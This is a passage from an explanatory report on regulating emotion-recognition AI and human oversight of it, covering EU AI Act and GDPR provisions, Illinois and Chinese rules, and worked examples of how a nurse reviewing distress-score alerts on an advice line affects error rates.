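The distress score meets none of the four conditions. It ranks callers before any human has assessed them and evaluates each one individually. In judging whether a task is preparatory, the Commission considers not only its timing but also its role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human choice. General background information can be preparatory, but a specific evaluation or recommendation plays a decisive role, so the score doesn't qualify even though it comes before the nurse's decision. A tool on the same phone line that only looked up the rules for sending an ambulance might qualify.

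### Whether the exemption is a loophole

Article 6(3) can look like a loophole because the company that benefits from the exemption decides whether it applies, and nobody has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale. Meeting one of the conditions is enough, so the provider doesn't also have to show that the system is harmless. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has any high-risk duties for that system, including those on human oversight, which gives a company that wants to avoid these duties a reason to claim that its product only does preparatory work.

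The provider must still document the reasoning behind its assessment, which national authorities can request, and register the system in a public EU database. In July 2026, EU lawmakers kept both duties but reduced the information the provider must register. They considered registration crucial for accountability but wanted to cut its cost.

The most important answer to the loophole argument is that a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability or behavior. Emotion recognition seems to qualify almost by definition, because biometric data are personal data and a reading of anger or distress is an evaluation of the person. A provider that admits its system recognizes emotions will therefore find it hard to claim the exemption.

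The European Commission considers permitted emotion recognition high-risk unless the exemption applies. Software that measured the mood of a crowd without evaluating anyone in it might be exempt. But the Commission treats the concert cameras in its example as high-risk, because they screen individual people to assess the mood of the audience.

Providers also can't escape the rules by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. If separate programs measured a caller's pitch, calculated the distress score and rearranged the queue, the Commission would assess them together. National authorities can re-examine a provider's classification, order corrections and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy.

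These safeguards leave little room to exempt emotion recognition lawfully. Wrongful exemptions are the greater danger, because they will last until an authority investigates. The definition of emotion recognition may also keep more systems out of the high-risk category than Article 6(3) does. Software that scores the mood of customers' emails isn't emotion recognition under the Act, so it needs no exemption. It is high-risk only if its use appears elsewhere in Annex III, as many uses in hiring do.

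### Lie detectors

Annex III lists polygraphs and similar tools twice, in point 6(b) for law enforcement and in point 7(a) for migration, asylum and border control. A police force or border agency that uses AI as a lie detector will therefore have to meet the oversight requirements. The listing covers these tools only where EU or national law already permits their use, so the Act gives no new power to a police force that is barred from using polygraphs.

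The Commission would exempt a program that border authorities use to file visa documents in folders and mark exact duplicates, provided that it suggests no "credibility assessments". A lie detector can't easily qualify as this kind of clerical software, because judging whether an applicant is telling the truth is a credibility assessment.

Both entries concern public authorities and those who act on their behalf, so neither would apply to a private insurer that tested its own customers for lies. The insurer's system might still count as emotion recognition, because the legal definition includes intentions as well as emotions and the Commission reads both broadly. An intention to deceive seems to fit, but none of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition is a lie detector. The ban on emotion recognition at work mentions emotions but not intentions, so an employer's lie detector could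 be banned or merely high-risk, depending on whether regulators read the ban to include intentions.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 applies. It is mainly a rule about design: the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify steps for the deployer to take. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

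- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

This list does not include making the final decision. Article 14 guarantees that a person can step in, but it allows software to act by itself until someone does. A deployer might satisfy it by having one supervisor watch an automatic process, if that is enough for the risks involved.

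The Act does require human confirmation of every case for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems compare people's faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The Act has no equivalent rule for emotion recognition. This is strange, because people can check a match by comparing the face with a photograph, but they have nothing so definite to check a reading of anger against.

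Article 14 does more for the caller the nurse is talking to than for distressed callers who score below the cut-off, because she receives no alert about them. The duty to let reviewers monitor the system for unexpected results might require the provider to show nurses a sample of low-scoring calls, but Article 14 doesn't specify this. The provider must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but doesn't have to show that they resist it.

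More precise technical standards should eventually define what is enough, and a system that conforms to them will be legally presumed to comply. But standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until those are published, providers have little official help in testing a design against Article 14.

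### What the deployer must provide

A nurse can override an emotion-sensing system's reading only if her employer lets her. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A health service that taught its nurses how the readings work but disciplined them for overriding one would not be giving them authority.

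The article doesn't mention time or limit how many cases a reviewer may handle, and it leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. If the advice line had so few nurses that each could spend only a minute on a call, a regulator could argue that the nurses lacked the "necessary support", but would have to rely on that general phrase.

Other duties in Article 26 affect how much a reviewer can achieve. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, which would matter if many callers had poor connections or spoke a dialect the developers had ignored. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend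 the system's use. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change the separate requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent.

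### When the oversight duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The new date won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. European Union lawmakers explain that this rule applies to a type and model, not to each unit. If a company lawfully sold one unit before that date, it can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements.

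For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A public advice line that bought its software in 2026 and never changed it would have until then to comply. A product made only for private clinics or insurers has no such deadline, so reviewers there could work indefinitely without the protections of Articles 14 and 26 as long as the product's design stayed the same.

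### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data such as health information, which a distress score may well be.

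Green objected to the word "solely" because an organization can add someone who approves everything. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), named after a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan based on a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

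The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

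The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning extends naturally to a company that sells emotion readings to others. If an outside company calculated the distress scores and the nurses gave urgent treatment to almost everyone above the cut-off, a caller could argue that the company's score was the decision, even though a nurse spoke to her. That argument would be much weaker if the nurses often departed from the score after listening. The Court did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow a score before they draw strongly on it, so the outcome would depend on how the nurses actually worked.

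No human decides the order of the queue, so a caller would not need SCHUFA to show that the processing was automated. She would still have to show that waiting longer affected her significantly, which seems plausible if she was in acute distress and the delay put her in danger.

The AI Act classifies the system by its purpose, so the nurse's presence does not change its classification. Under the GDPR, however, what she does can determine whether Article 22 applies. It does not apply if she makes up her own mind, but if she approves every score, the service is exposed to the claim that the decision is automated.

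### Notice, explanation and contest

People can object to a reading only if they know it exists. Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them, except for some systems that the law permits for dealing with crime. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, well before the oversight rules. *Label Me This* (Jones Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on it on 12 November. The law firm remarks that a label on AI-generated content doesn't tell people what to do if the content is wrong, and a notice about emotion recognition can have the same weakness. From December 2027, Article 26 will also require deployers to tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them. For police uses, separate data protection rules govern what people must be told.

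Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not a human was involved. For example, if a nurse refused to send a caller an ambulance, the caller could ask what part the system's score had played.

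People can also use the GDPR to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), another credit case, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

The right to contest a decision is narrower. When an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. The AI Act gives people no matching right to have an individual decision reconsidered. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority enforces the rules on systems and does not decide individual cases, such as whether a caller should have been sent an ambulance.

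If a nurse genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the caller loses the guaranteed right to be heard and to challenge the result. The caller keeps her right to an explanation and any appeal that national law or the health service provides, though appeals may not work well in practice. The law is based on the assumption that a human decision-maker will already have heard her, but an official who reads only a score and a file has not done so.

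### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, limits how licensed professionals such as psychologists, counselors and social workers may use AI in their therapy work. They can use it for scheduling and billing. They can also use it for tasks such as keeping therapy notes under certain conditions, including the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. They remain fully responsible for the AI's output.

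Under the act, AI may generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them. But professionals may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and the prohibition has no exception for readings that a professional has reviewed. A psychologist in Illinois could therefore consider a treatment plan that software had drafted, but could not use software that classified her client's voice as anxious.

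This may look inconsistent, since a mistaken treatment plan could do more harm than a mistaken reading. One possible justification is that a therapist can check each step of a plan against what she knows about the client. A bare statement that the client is anxious gives her less to check and might influence how she interprets everything he says afterwards. The act gives no reason for the difference. Its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy.

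Unlike the EU's definition, the prohibition isn't limited to biometric data, so software that inferred sadness from a client's written messages would fall under its plain wording. But the act's definition of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so by its wording the prohibition doesn't bind a psychiatrist. The act doesn't apply at all to religious counseling, peer support or self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. An ordinary nurse on a medical advice line would probably also be outside it, because she doesn't hold one of the listed licenses and usually isn't providing therapy. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

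### China

In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes measures that five Chinese government bodies published on 10 April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational services unless these offer such interaction.

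Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions, but China's rules give companies a reason to build systems that do. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must collect these contact details in advance, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify and respond to extreme situations. Companies will struggle to meet these duties across a million users without software that infers distress from what people write or say.

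An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. For the measures now in force, Latham & Watkins mention only the duties to intervene and to contact someone, though their summary may have left out the takeover requirement. If regulators dropped it, a provider could meet the duty to intervene with an automated response, leaving the guardian as the first human involved.

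A guardian may know the user well and be able to reach her quickly, but he is not a reviewer, because he learns of the reading only after the provider has acted on it. Latham & Watkins describe no requirement for an employee to check the reading before the provider makes contact. If the reading is a false alarm, the provider will already have told a parent or friend that the user may be suicidal.

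## Where the human stands in the process

The AI Act lets a health service choose between a nurse who checks every case and a supervisor who watches an automatic process. That choice largely determines which mistakes a human can correct. For example, suppose a man rings the advice line at nine in the evening. He is in acute distress, but he speaks slowly and evenly. The software scores his voice at 0.62, below the cut-off of 0.8, so he would stay in the ordinary queue, where the wait is 50 minutes.

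### One call under five arrangements

The service could require a nurse to approve every caller's place in the queue. She sees the score and the place the software proposes, and she can play the caller's recorded answer and change his place. At half a minute each, 1,000 callers would take her more than eight hours, a full shift. She can catch the mistake about this man if she plays the recording and his words reveal what his voice does not. If she only compares his score of 0.62 with the cutoff of 0.8, she will confirm that he should wait. She never learns of people who hang up before leaving a recording. If the designers count moving a caller forward as an action that needs approval, but not leaving him where he is, this man's case never reaches her.

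That narrower kind of approval amounts to alert review, in which the nurse examines only callers who score at or above the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 produces 30 alerts a day, so the same shift allows more than 16 minutes for each, long enough to speak to the caller. She can keep the 20 false alarms in the ordinary queue. But at this cut-off the software misses the man and nine other distressed callers, and she can't add anyone to the urgent group. However good her judgement, the service will move at most half of the distressed callers forward. A cut-off of 0.5 would alert her to the man and 113 other callers, but leave her about four minutes for each.

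Under live supervision, the software rearranges the queue by itself while a supervisor watches a screen of callers, scores and waiting times. She can move any caller or switch the software off. In theory she has 50 minutes to notice the man, but his row is one of dozens and nothing makes it stand out. She is more likely to spot a fault that affects many callers, such as a run of high scores from a noisy line. Even that is hard to do all evening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring. If she switches the software off, callers it had rightly moved forward go back to waiting their turn.

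If the software could send police as well as reorder the queue, the supervisor might have only seconds to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system that selects people for arrest can harm them before a human assesses the case and releases them.

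A person could instead review the case only when the caller appeals. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose bringing in human experts this way in *How AI can learn from the law*. The reviewer may have days and the full record, and she can learn of a mistake that produced no alert, because the caller knows he was in distress. But if he appeals a week later, she can only correct the record and apologize. An appeal can shorten his wait only if he makes it while waiting, for instance by pressing a key to reach a person. The reviewer never learns of mistakes about people who don't appeal. Some of them are too unwell to complain, and others were wrongly flagged as distressed and were glad of a quick answer.

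In the last arrangement, a nurse listens to the recording and rates its urgency before she sees the software's score, and she can then change her rating. She can catch missed callers as well as false alarms, and the score may draw her attention to distress that she overlooked. In the experiments on legal judgements in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged more accurately before they saw a wrong AI assessment than after. Like approval, this arrangement requires somebody to attend to all 1,000 callers. It also doesn't reveal errors that the nurse and the software share. If the man's answer is vague as well as calm, both may rate him as able to wait.

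A nurse's first rating may be less independent than it looks. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) imagine a clinician who has overseen an intensive-care warning system for so long that its models shape how she perceives danger, even when she overrides it. Similarly, a nurse who has worked with distress scores for a year may have learned from them to find a steady voice reassuring.

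### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "human in the loop" has several origins. The human was a user who prevents unintended harm in aviation, someone who authorizes consequential actions in work on autonomous weapons, and someone whose responses help to train the model in machine learning. A company could therefore apply the phrase to a worker who labels old recordings and never affects a live call. Wilson and colleagues point to another ambiguity. A person in an engineer's control loop receives information and sends instructions back, but a colleague kept "in the loop" may only receive information.

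Baum and Laux propose a clearer test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process can't produce a decision without her, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the process runs anyway but she can stop or change it, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts only with human approval is one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the person's role completely. For example, if the software proposes a police visit while the nurse is away from her desk, the police go under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

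| Arrangement | If the reviewer does nothing | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The caller gets no place in the queue | In the loop |
| Alert review | Callers with alerts don't move forward; everyone else waits as usual | In the loop for alerts, out of the loop for other callers |
| Live supervision | The software's order stands | On the loop |
| Appeal | The original decision stands | On the loop, but only if the caller asks |
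| Judging first | The caller gets no rating and no place | In the loop |

"Out of the loop" normally describes a deliberate choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which examines recruiting software, follows earlier work in reserving the term for situations where people lack the knowledge or speed to respond well, such as collision detection. On the advice line, alert review leaves 970 callers a day without a human check on their place in the queue, though nobody has decided that a nurse would lack the knowledge or speed to help them.

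"Over the loop" is the least settled label. Some writers use it as a synonym for "on the loop", and others use it for people who set a system's limits and judge its overall results without handling individual cases. Baum and Laux classify that work as on-the-loop oversight done in advance or after a delay. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their category of delayed oversight to tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

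The label "human in the loop" also means little until someone specifies which decision it refers to. In the service's original design, a nurse is in the loop for medical advice, because no caller gets any until she picks up, but nobody is in the loop for the order of the queue. A brochure that promised "a human in the loop" would be accurate about the advice but would mislead the waiting caller about how the queue is ordered.

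### What "the human has the final say" leaves open

The person who makes the final decision may have little left to decide after the earlier steps. Imagine two nurses who each have the final say on how to respond to callers. One has 20 seconds per caller, sees only the system's score, and must justify any departure from it in writing. The other talks to each caller for ten minutes and can send an ambulance without asking anyone. Kaya and Bogers describe recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal who may skip the software's suggested candidates and search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. They correctly call this human in the loop, but the label would also fit a clerk who had to confirm the same list of suggestions and so had far less control.

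The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. A system can meet one condition without meeting the others. From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Polish employment offices could override software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, contains more practical questions, such as whether each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and whether overriding is part of the written job description.

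Gaube and colleagues divide the task of noticing an error into steps, and the man's call could go wrong at any of them. If the screen shows only his score, the nurse lacks the information she needs, and more training won't supply it. If she has the recording but only half a minute, she may not hear the sentence that matters. The mistake is mainly one of judgement only if she hears that sentence but takes his even tone as a sign that he is coping.

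In Baum and Laux's view, a nurse who clicks "approve" for every caller without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the software. A well-prepared supervisor on the loop might protect callers better, even though the software can act without her approval.

### What an appeal needs

To challenge his wait, the man has to know that software assessed his voice, what score he got, what the cut-off was, and who can change the result. A recorded message that "we answer the most urgent calls first" contains none of this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that a challenge must be easy to file, the second reviewer must be impartial, and the deadlines must be fixed in advance. British law now requires some of these things for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making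 in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, describes the safeguards in *What are the ADM safeguards?* They include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

If a nurse made the decision, the man must also find out how she used the score. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that a person can use even a good prediction in an objectionable way. The nurse may have ignored his score, treated it as decisive, or let it influence how she interpreted what he told her. Unless she recorded her reasons, her involvement makes the decision harder to challenge than one the software made alone.

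A person who knows the score may still be unable to test it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) separates understanding a decision from being able to check it, and identifies five ways a challenge can fail. People may get no reasons, be unable to obtain evidence, have nowhere to take their challenge, face a reviewer who has no clear criteria, or win and see nothing corrected.

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes become legal cases, and doesn't claim that access caused the successes. The way Stewart coded borderline cases may also widen the gap. Those cases were recorded as partial access if challengers could make specific, testable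 claims about the system, and such challengers probably had stronger cases anyway. The man therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much access would improve his chances.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) identify three kinds of evidence that should change a decision even by the standards of the organization that made it. The simplest is evidence that the input was wrong. For example, the man's sister may have dialled for him and left the recording, so the score describes her voice.

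Models that perform equally well overall can also disagree about one person, because developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Suppose the developers train ten such models and four of them score the man above 0.8. Whether or not his voice warrants a score above 0.8, at least four of the ten models are wrong about him. If the recording is correct and nobody has a reason to prefer one model, the chance that the service's own model misjudged his voice is at least about 40%. Nobody could tell this from the score of 0.62 alone.

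The third kind is evidence the software never used, such as the man's words, a partner's account or his medical history. It matters most for emotion sensing, because a model can summarize his voice perfectly and still be wrong about his state. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Human reviewers aren't ideal, so the proof supports letting him submit evidence but doesn't show that reviewers will use it well.

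Explanations of the score are weaker grounds. Suppose the service tells the man that a slightly higher pitch would have moved him to the front. He may reasonably object that so small a difference shouldn't matter. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if he is right, this means only that the model errs somewhere among callers similar to him, and his own result may still be correct. A second reviewer who sees only the score and its explanation is therefore in much the same position as the first. She needs the recording, the nurse's notes, a record of what happened to him afterwards and, above all, a conversation with him. Forming her own view before looking at the score would also help.

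All this assumes that the caller and the service both want an accurate answer. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open what should happen when the caller's interests conflict with the service's. If police come to a caller's door because of his high score, he has reason to insist that he is calm even if he isn't, so the reviewer has to hear him out without treating his denial as proof.

### Reviewing cases and governing the system

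An appeal can succeed without fixing the cause of the problem. Suppose the second reviewer finds that the software worked as intended and that 0.62 was a fair summary of the man's voice. In that case, he waited because of where the cut-off was set. She can make an exception for him, but later callers with the same score will wait just as long unless the people who choose the cut-off change it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases, and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions. On the advice line, the nurse can change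 the man's place in the queue. A clinical lead with figures for the whole service could discover that the software misses speakers of one dialect twice as often as other callers. A single nurse is unlikely to notice this, because she takes only a few such calls and each caller seems to have had a long wait.

Finding missed callers requires checking calls that produced no alert. The EDPS checklist recommends examining a fixed share of logged decisions, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes included. A random tenth of the 970 callers a day without an alert would be 97 people, about one of them in acute distress. After a month the service would have found roughly 30 such callers, enough for a rough estimate of how many it misses but too few to compare small groups. Staff would need to ring some of the sampled callers back, because reviewers who only replayed the recordings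 might be misled by the same steady voices that misled the system.

Such a sample also helps interpret the override rate, which the checklist suggests tracking. If nurses reject 2% of alerts, either the software is very accurate or the nurses have stopped thinking about its scores. At this cut-off two in three alerts are false, so 2% would be a bad sign. The EDPS adds that an organization should not put a system into use if people must often intervene to make it work correctly or prevent harm. That standard may be too strict for the advice line, where a false alarm might take a nurse only a few minutes, but it would be reasonable if each alert sent police to someone's home.

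The same person can review cases and help to govern the system, but the two roles conflict. Baum and Laux observe that a nurse who must act before the queue can move is part of the process she is supposed to judge from outside. They recommend adding an independent overseer at another level of the organization. But with more overseers, it can become unclear who is answerable, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. A service has to name the person who can change the cut-off and the person who can withdraw the software, and nurses need a way to reach them. The EDPS would also let reviewers halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal. On the advice line, a nurse who noticed at nine in the evening that the scores made no sense could then switch them off without waiting for the clinical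 lead to come in the next morning.

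## When a human check improves on the machine's reading

A nurse who reviews alerts can remove them but can't add any, so her value depends on which ones she removes. Suppose the advice line grows until it takes 10,000 calls a week, 100 of them from people in acute distress. The software detects 80 of these 100 people. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900 callers, which makes 990 false alarms. Only 7.5% of the week's 1,070 alerts are right, because there are 99 other callers for every one in acute distress.

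### What the reviewer gains and loses

Suppose a careful nurse examines every alert. She keeps 80% of the true alerts and rejects 70% of the false alarms, which leaves 64 distressed callers and 297 others. The share of correct alerts rises to 17.7%, and 693 people avoid an urgent response they didn't need. But she rejects 16 distressed callers whom the software had found.

Dividing 693 by 16 gives about 43. Her check does more good than harm unless failing a distressed caller is more than 43 times as bad as giving someone an unnecessary urgent response. If the urgent response is a five-minute call, failing a distressed caller probably is that much worse, so the service would do better to ring everyone the software flags. The check is much easier to justify if the response is a police visit.

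A hurried nurse accepts 80% of the alerts without examining them and judges the rest as well as the careful nurse does. She passes on alerts for about 77 distressed callers and 851 others, so 8.3% of the alerts she passes on are correct, which is hardly better than with no review.

Neither nurse sees the 20 distressed callers who produced no alert. With the careful nurse, 36 of the 100 distressed callers end up in the ordinary queue, 20 because of the software and 16 because of her.

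### When the same cue misleads both

The 17.7% figure assumes that the nurse and the software err independently. In other words, she is as likely to misjudge an ordinary caller whom the software has flagged as one it hasn't, and the same holds for distressed callers. Each check then multiplies the odds that a caller is in acute distress, which start at 1 to 99. The software flags distressed callers eight times as often as others (80% against 10%), so an alert raises the odds to 8 to 99. The nurse keeps true alerts 2.67 times as often as false ones (80% against 30%), so her confirmation raises the odds to about 21 to 99, a probability of 17.7%.

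Suppose instead that one ordinary caller in ten is out of breath, and that breathlessness sounds like distress to both the nurse and the software. The software flags 660 of these 990 callers, but only 330 of the other 8,910. The nurse mistakes 90% of the breathless callers for distressed ones, but only 23% of the others. If the service tested her on a random sample of ordinary callers, she would still be wrong about 30% of them. But most of the false alarms that reach her now come from breathless people. She passes on 594 of those 660 alerts and 77 of the other 330, and only 8.7% of all the alerts she passes on are right.

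| | No review | Careful nurse | Hurried nurse | Nurse misled by the same cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed callers who get an urgent response | 80 | 64 | 77 | 64 |
| Other callers who get one | 990 | 297 | 851 | 671 |
| Share of urgent responses that are right | 7.5% | 17.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| Distressed callers the nurse rejects | 0 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| Distressed callers she never sees | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

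People and machines seem to make similar errors. Giordano and colleagues found that their voice models and human listeners both most often confused joy with surprise, fear with sadness, and disgust with sadness. For every model they compared, at least six of the ten most frequent confusions were also among the listeners' top ten. In the tests by Küntzler and colleagues, people and face-reading software both mistook fear for surprise and tended to label emotional film stills as neutral. These overlaps are in which emotions get confused, so they don't prove that people and machines fail on the same clips.

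More direct evidence comes from other kinds of judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. It simulated having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagreed. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time, despite not having seen its answer. This suggests that the cases an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

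A second machine may make the same mistakes as the first. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested several voice models on real conversations with patients. The models agreed with one another 90.8% of the time, but all of them missed almost every instance of sadness, fear and anger.

A reviewer's errors are more independent of the machine's when she has different evidence, such as the breathless caller's own explanation. The machine can also have evidence that the reviewer lacks. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025) used thermal, near-infrared and ordinary cameras to record the faces of 110 students watching short videos. A classifier used changes such as those in blood flow and skin temperature to identify which of five kinds of video a student was watching. It was right 43.65%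 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A human reviewer can't see these changes, so they are unlikely to mislead her in the same way, but she also can't check the reading by looking at the student.

All these calculations are based on the assumption that the nurse judges a caller as she would have without the alert, but seeing a reading can change how she interprets the caller.

### Telling cases apart and leaning towards an answer

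A nurse who reviews alerts may reject many of them because she is good at spotting false ones or because she is quick to reject anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. In this theory, each caller gives the nurse a weaker or stronger impression of distress. Distressed callers give stronger impressions on average, but some calm callers sound worse than some desperate ones. The nurse answers "distressed" whenever the impression is stronger than a criterion she sets herself, perhaps without noticing.

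Two observed rates are enough to estimate both her ability and her criterion. The hit rate is the share of distressed callers she calls distressed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other callers she calls distressed. The function z turns each rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

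c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first number, d′, measures how well she tells the two groups apart, and 0 means not at all. The second, c, measures her leaning toward one answer. It is negative if she readily answers "distressed", positive if she is reluctant to, and 0 if she leans neither way. Truth bias is one such leaning. Many researchers call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because the word also means the hit rate.

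Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why the percentage of correct answers can mislead. Two people try to recognize faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, but they are equally good at telling seen faces from new ones (both have a d′ of 2). The second is much more willing to say "seen it." Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of case. If an auditor counted only the wrong alerts a nurse caught, a nurse who rejected every alert would get a perfect score.

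*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports that ten people judged whether speakers in short clips sounded frustrated or neutral. They correctly identified 55.8% of the frustrated clips but also labelled 25.2% of the neutral ones as frustrated. They could hear the difference, but not well (d′ = 0.81), and they tended to answer "neutral" when in doubt (c = 0.26). A service that relied on such listeners would miss many frustrated callers, partly because of that tendency.

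On the advice line, the software's d′ is about 2.1 and the careful nurse's is about 1.4. She is worse than the software at telling distressed callers from others, yet her check more than doubled the share of alerts that were right. Much of that improvement comes from requiring a caller to pass two tests instead of one, and the service could get some of it without her by raising the software's cut-off. If the software's d′ stayed the same and the service raised the cut-off until it detected 64 distressed callers, there would be about 384 false alarms, compared with 297 with the nurse. Her judgement therefore accounts for about 87 of the 693 people her check spares an unnecessary response. When the same cue misleads both her and the software, her check leaves 671 false alarms, and the service would do much better to raise the cut-off than to employ her as a check.

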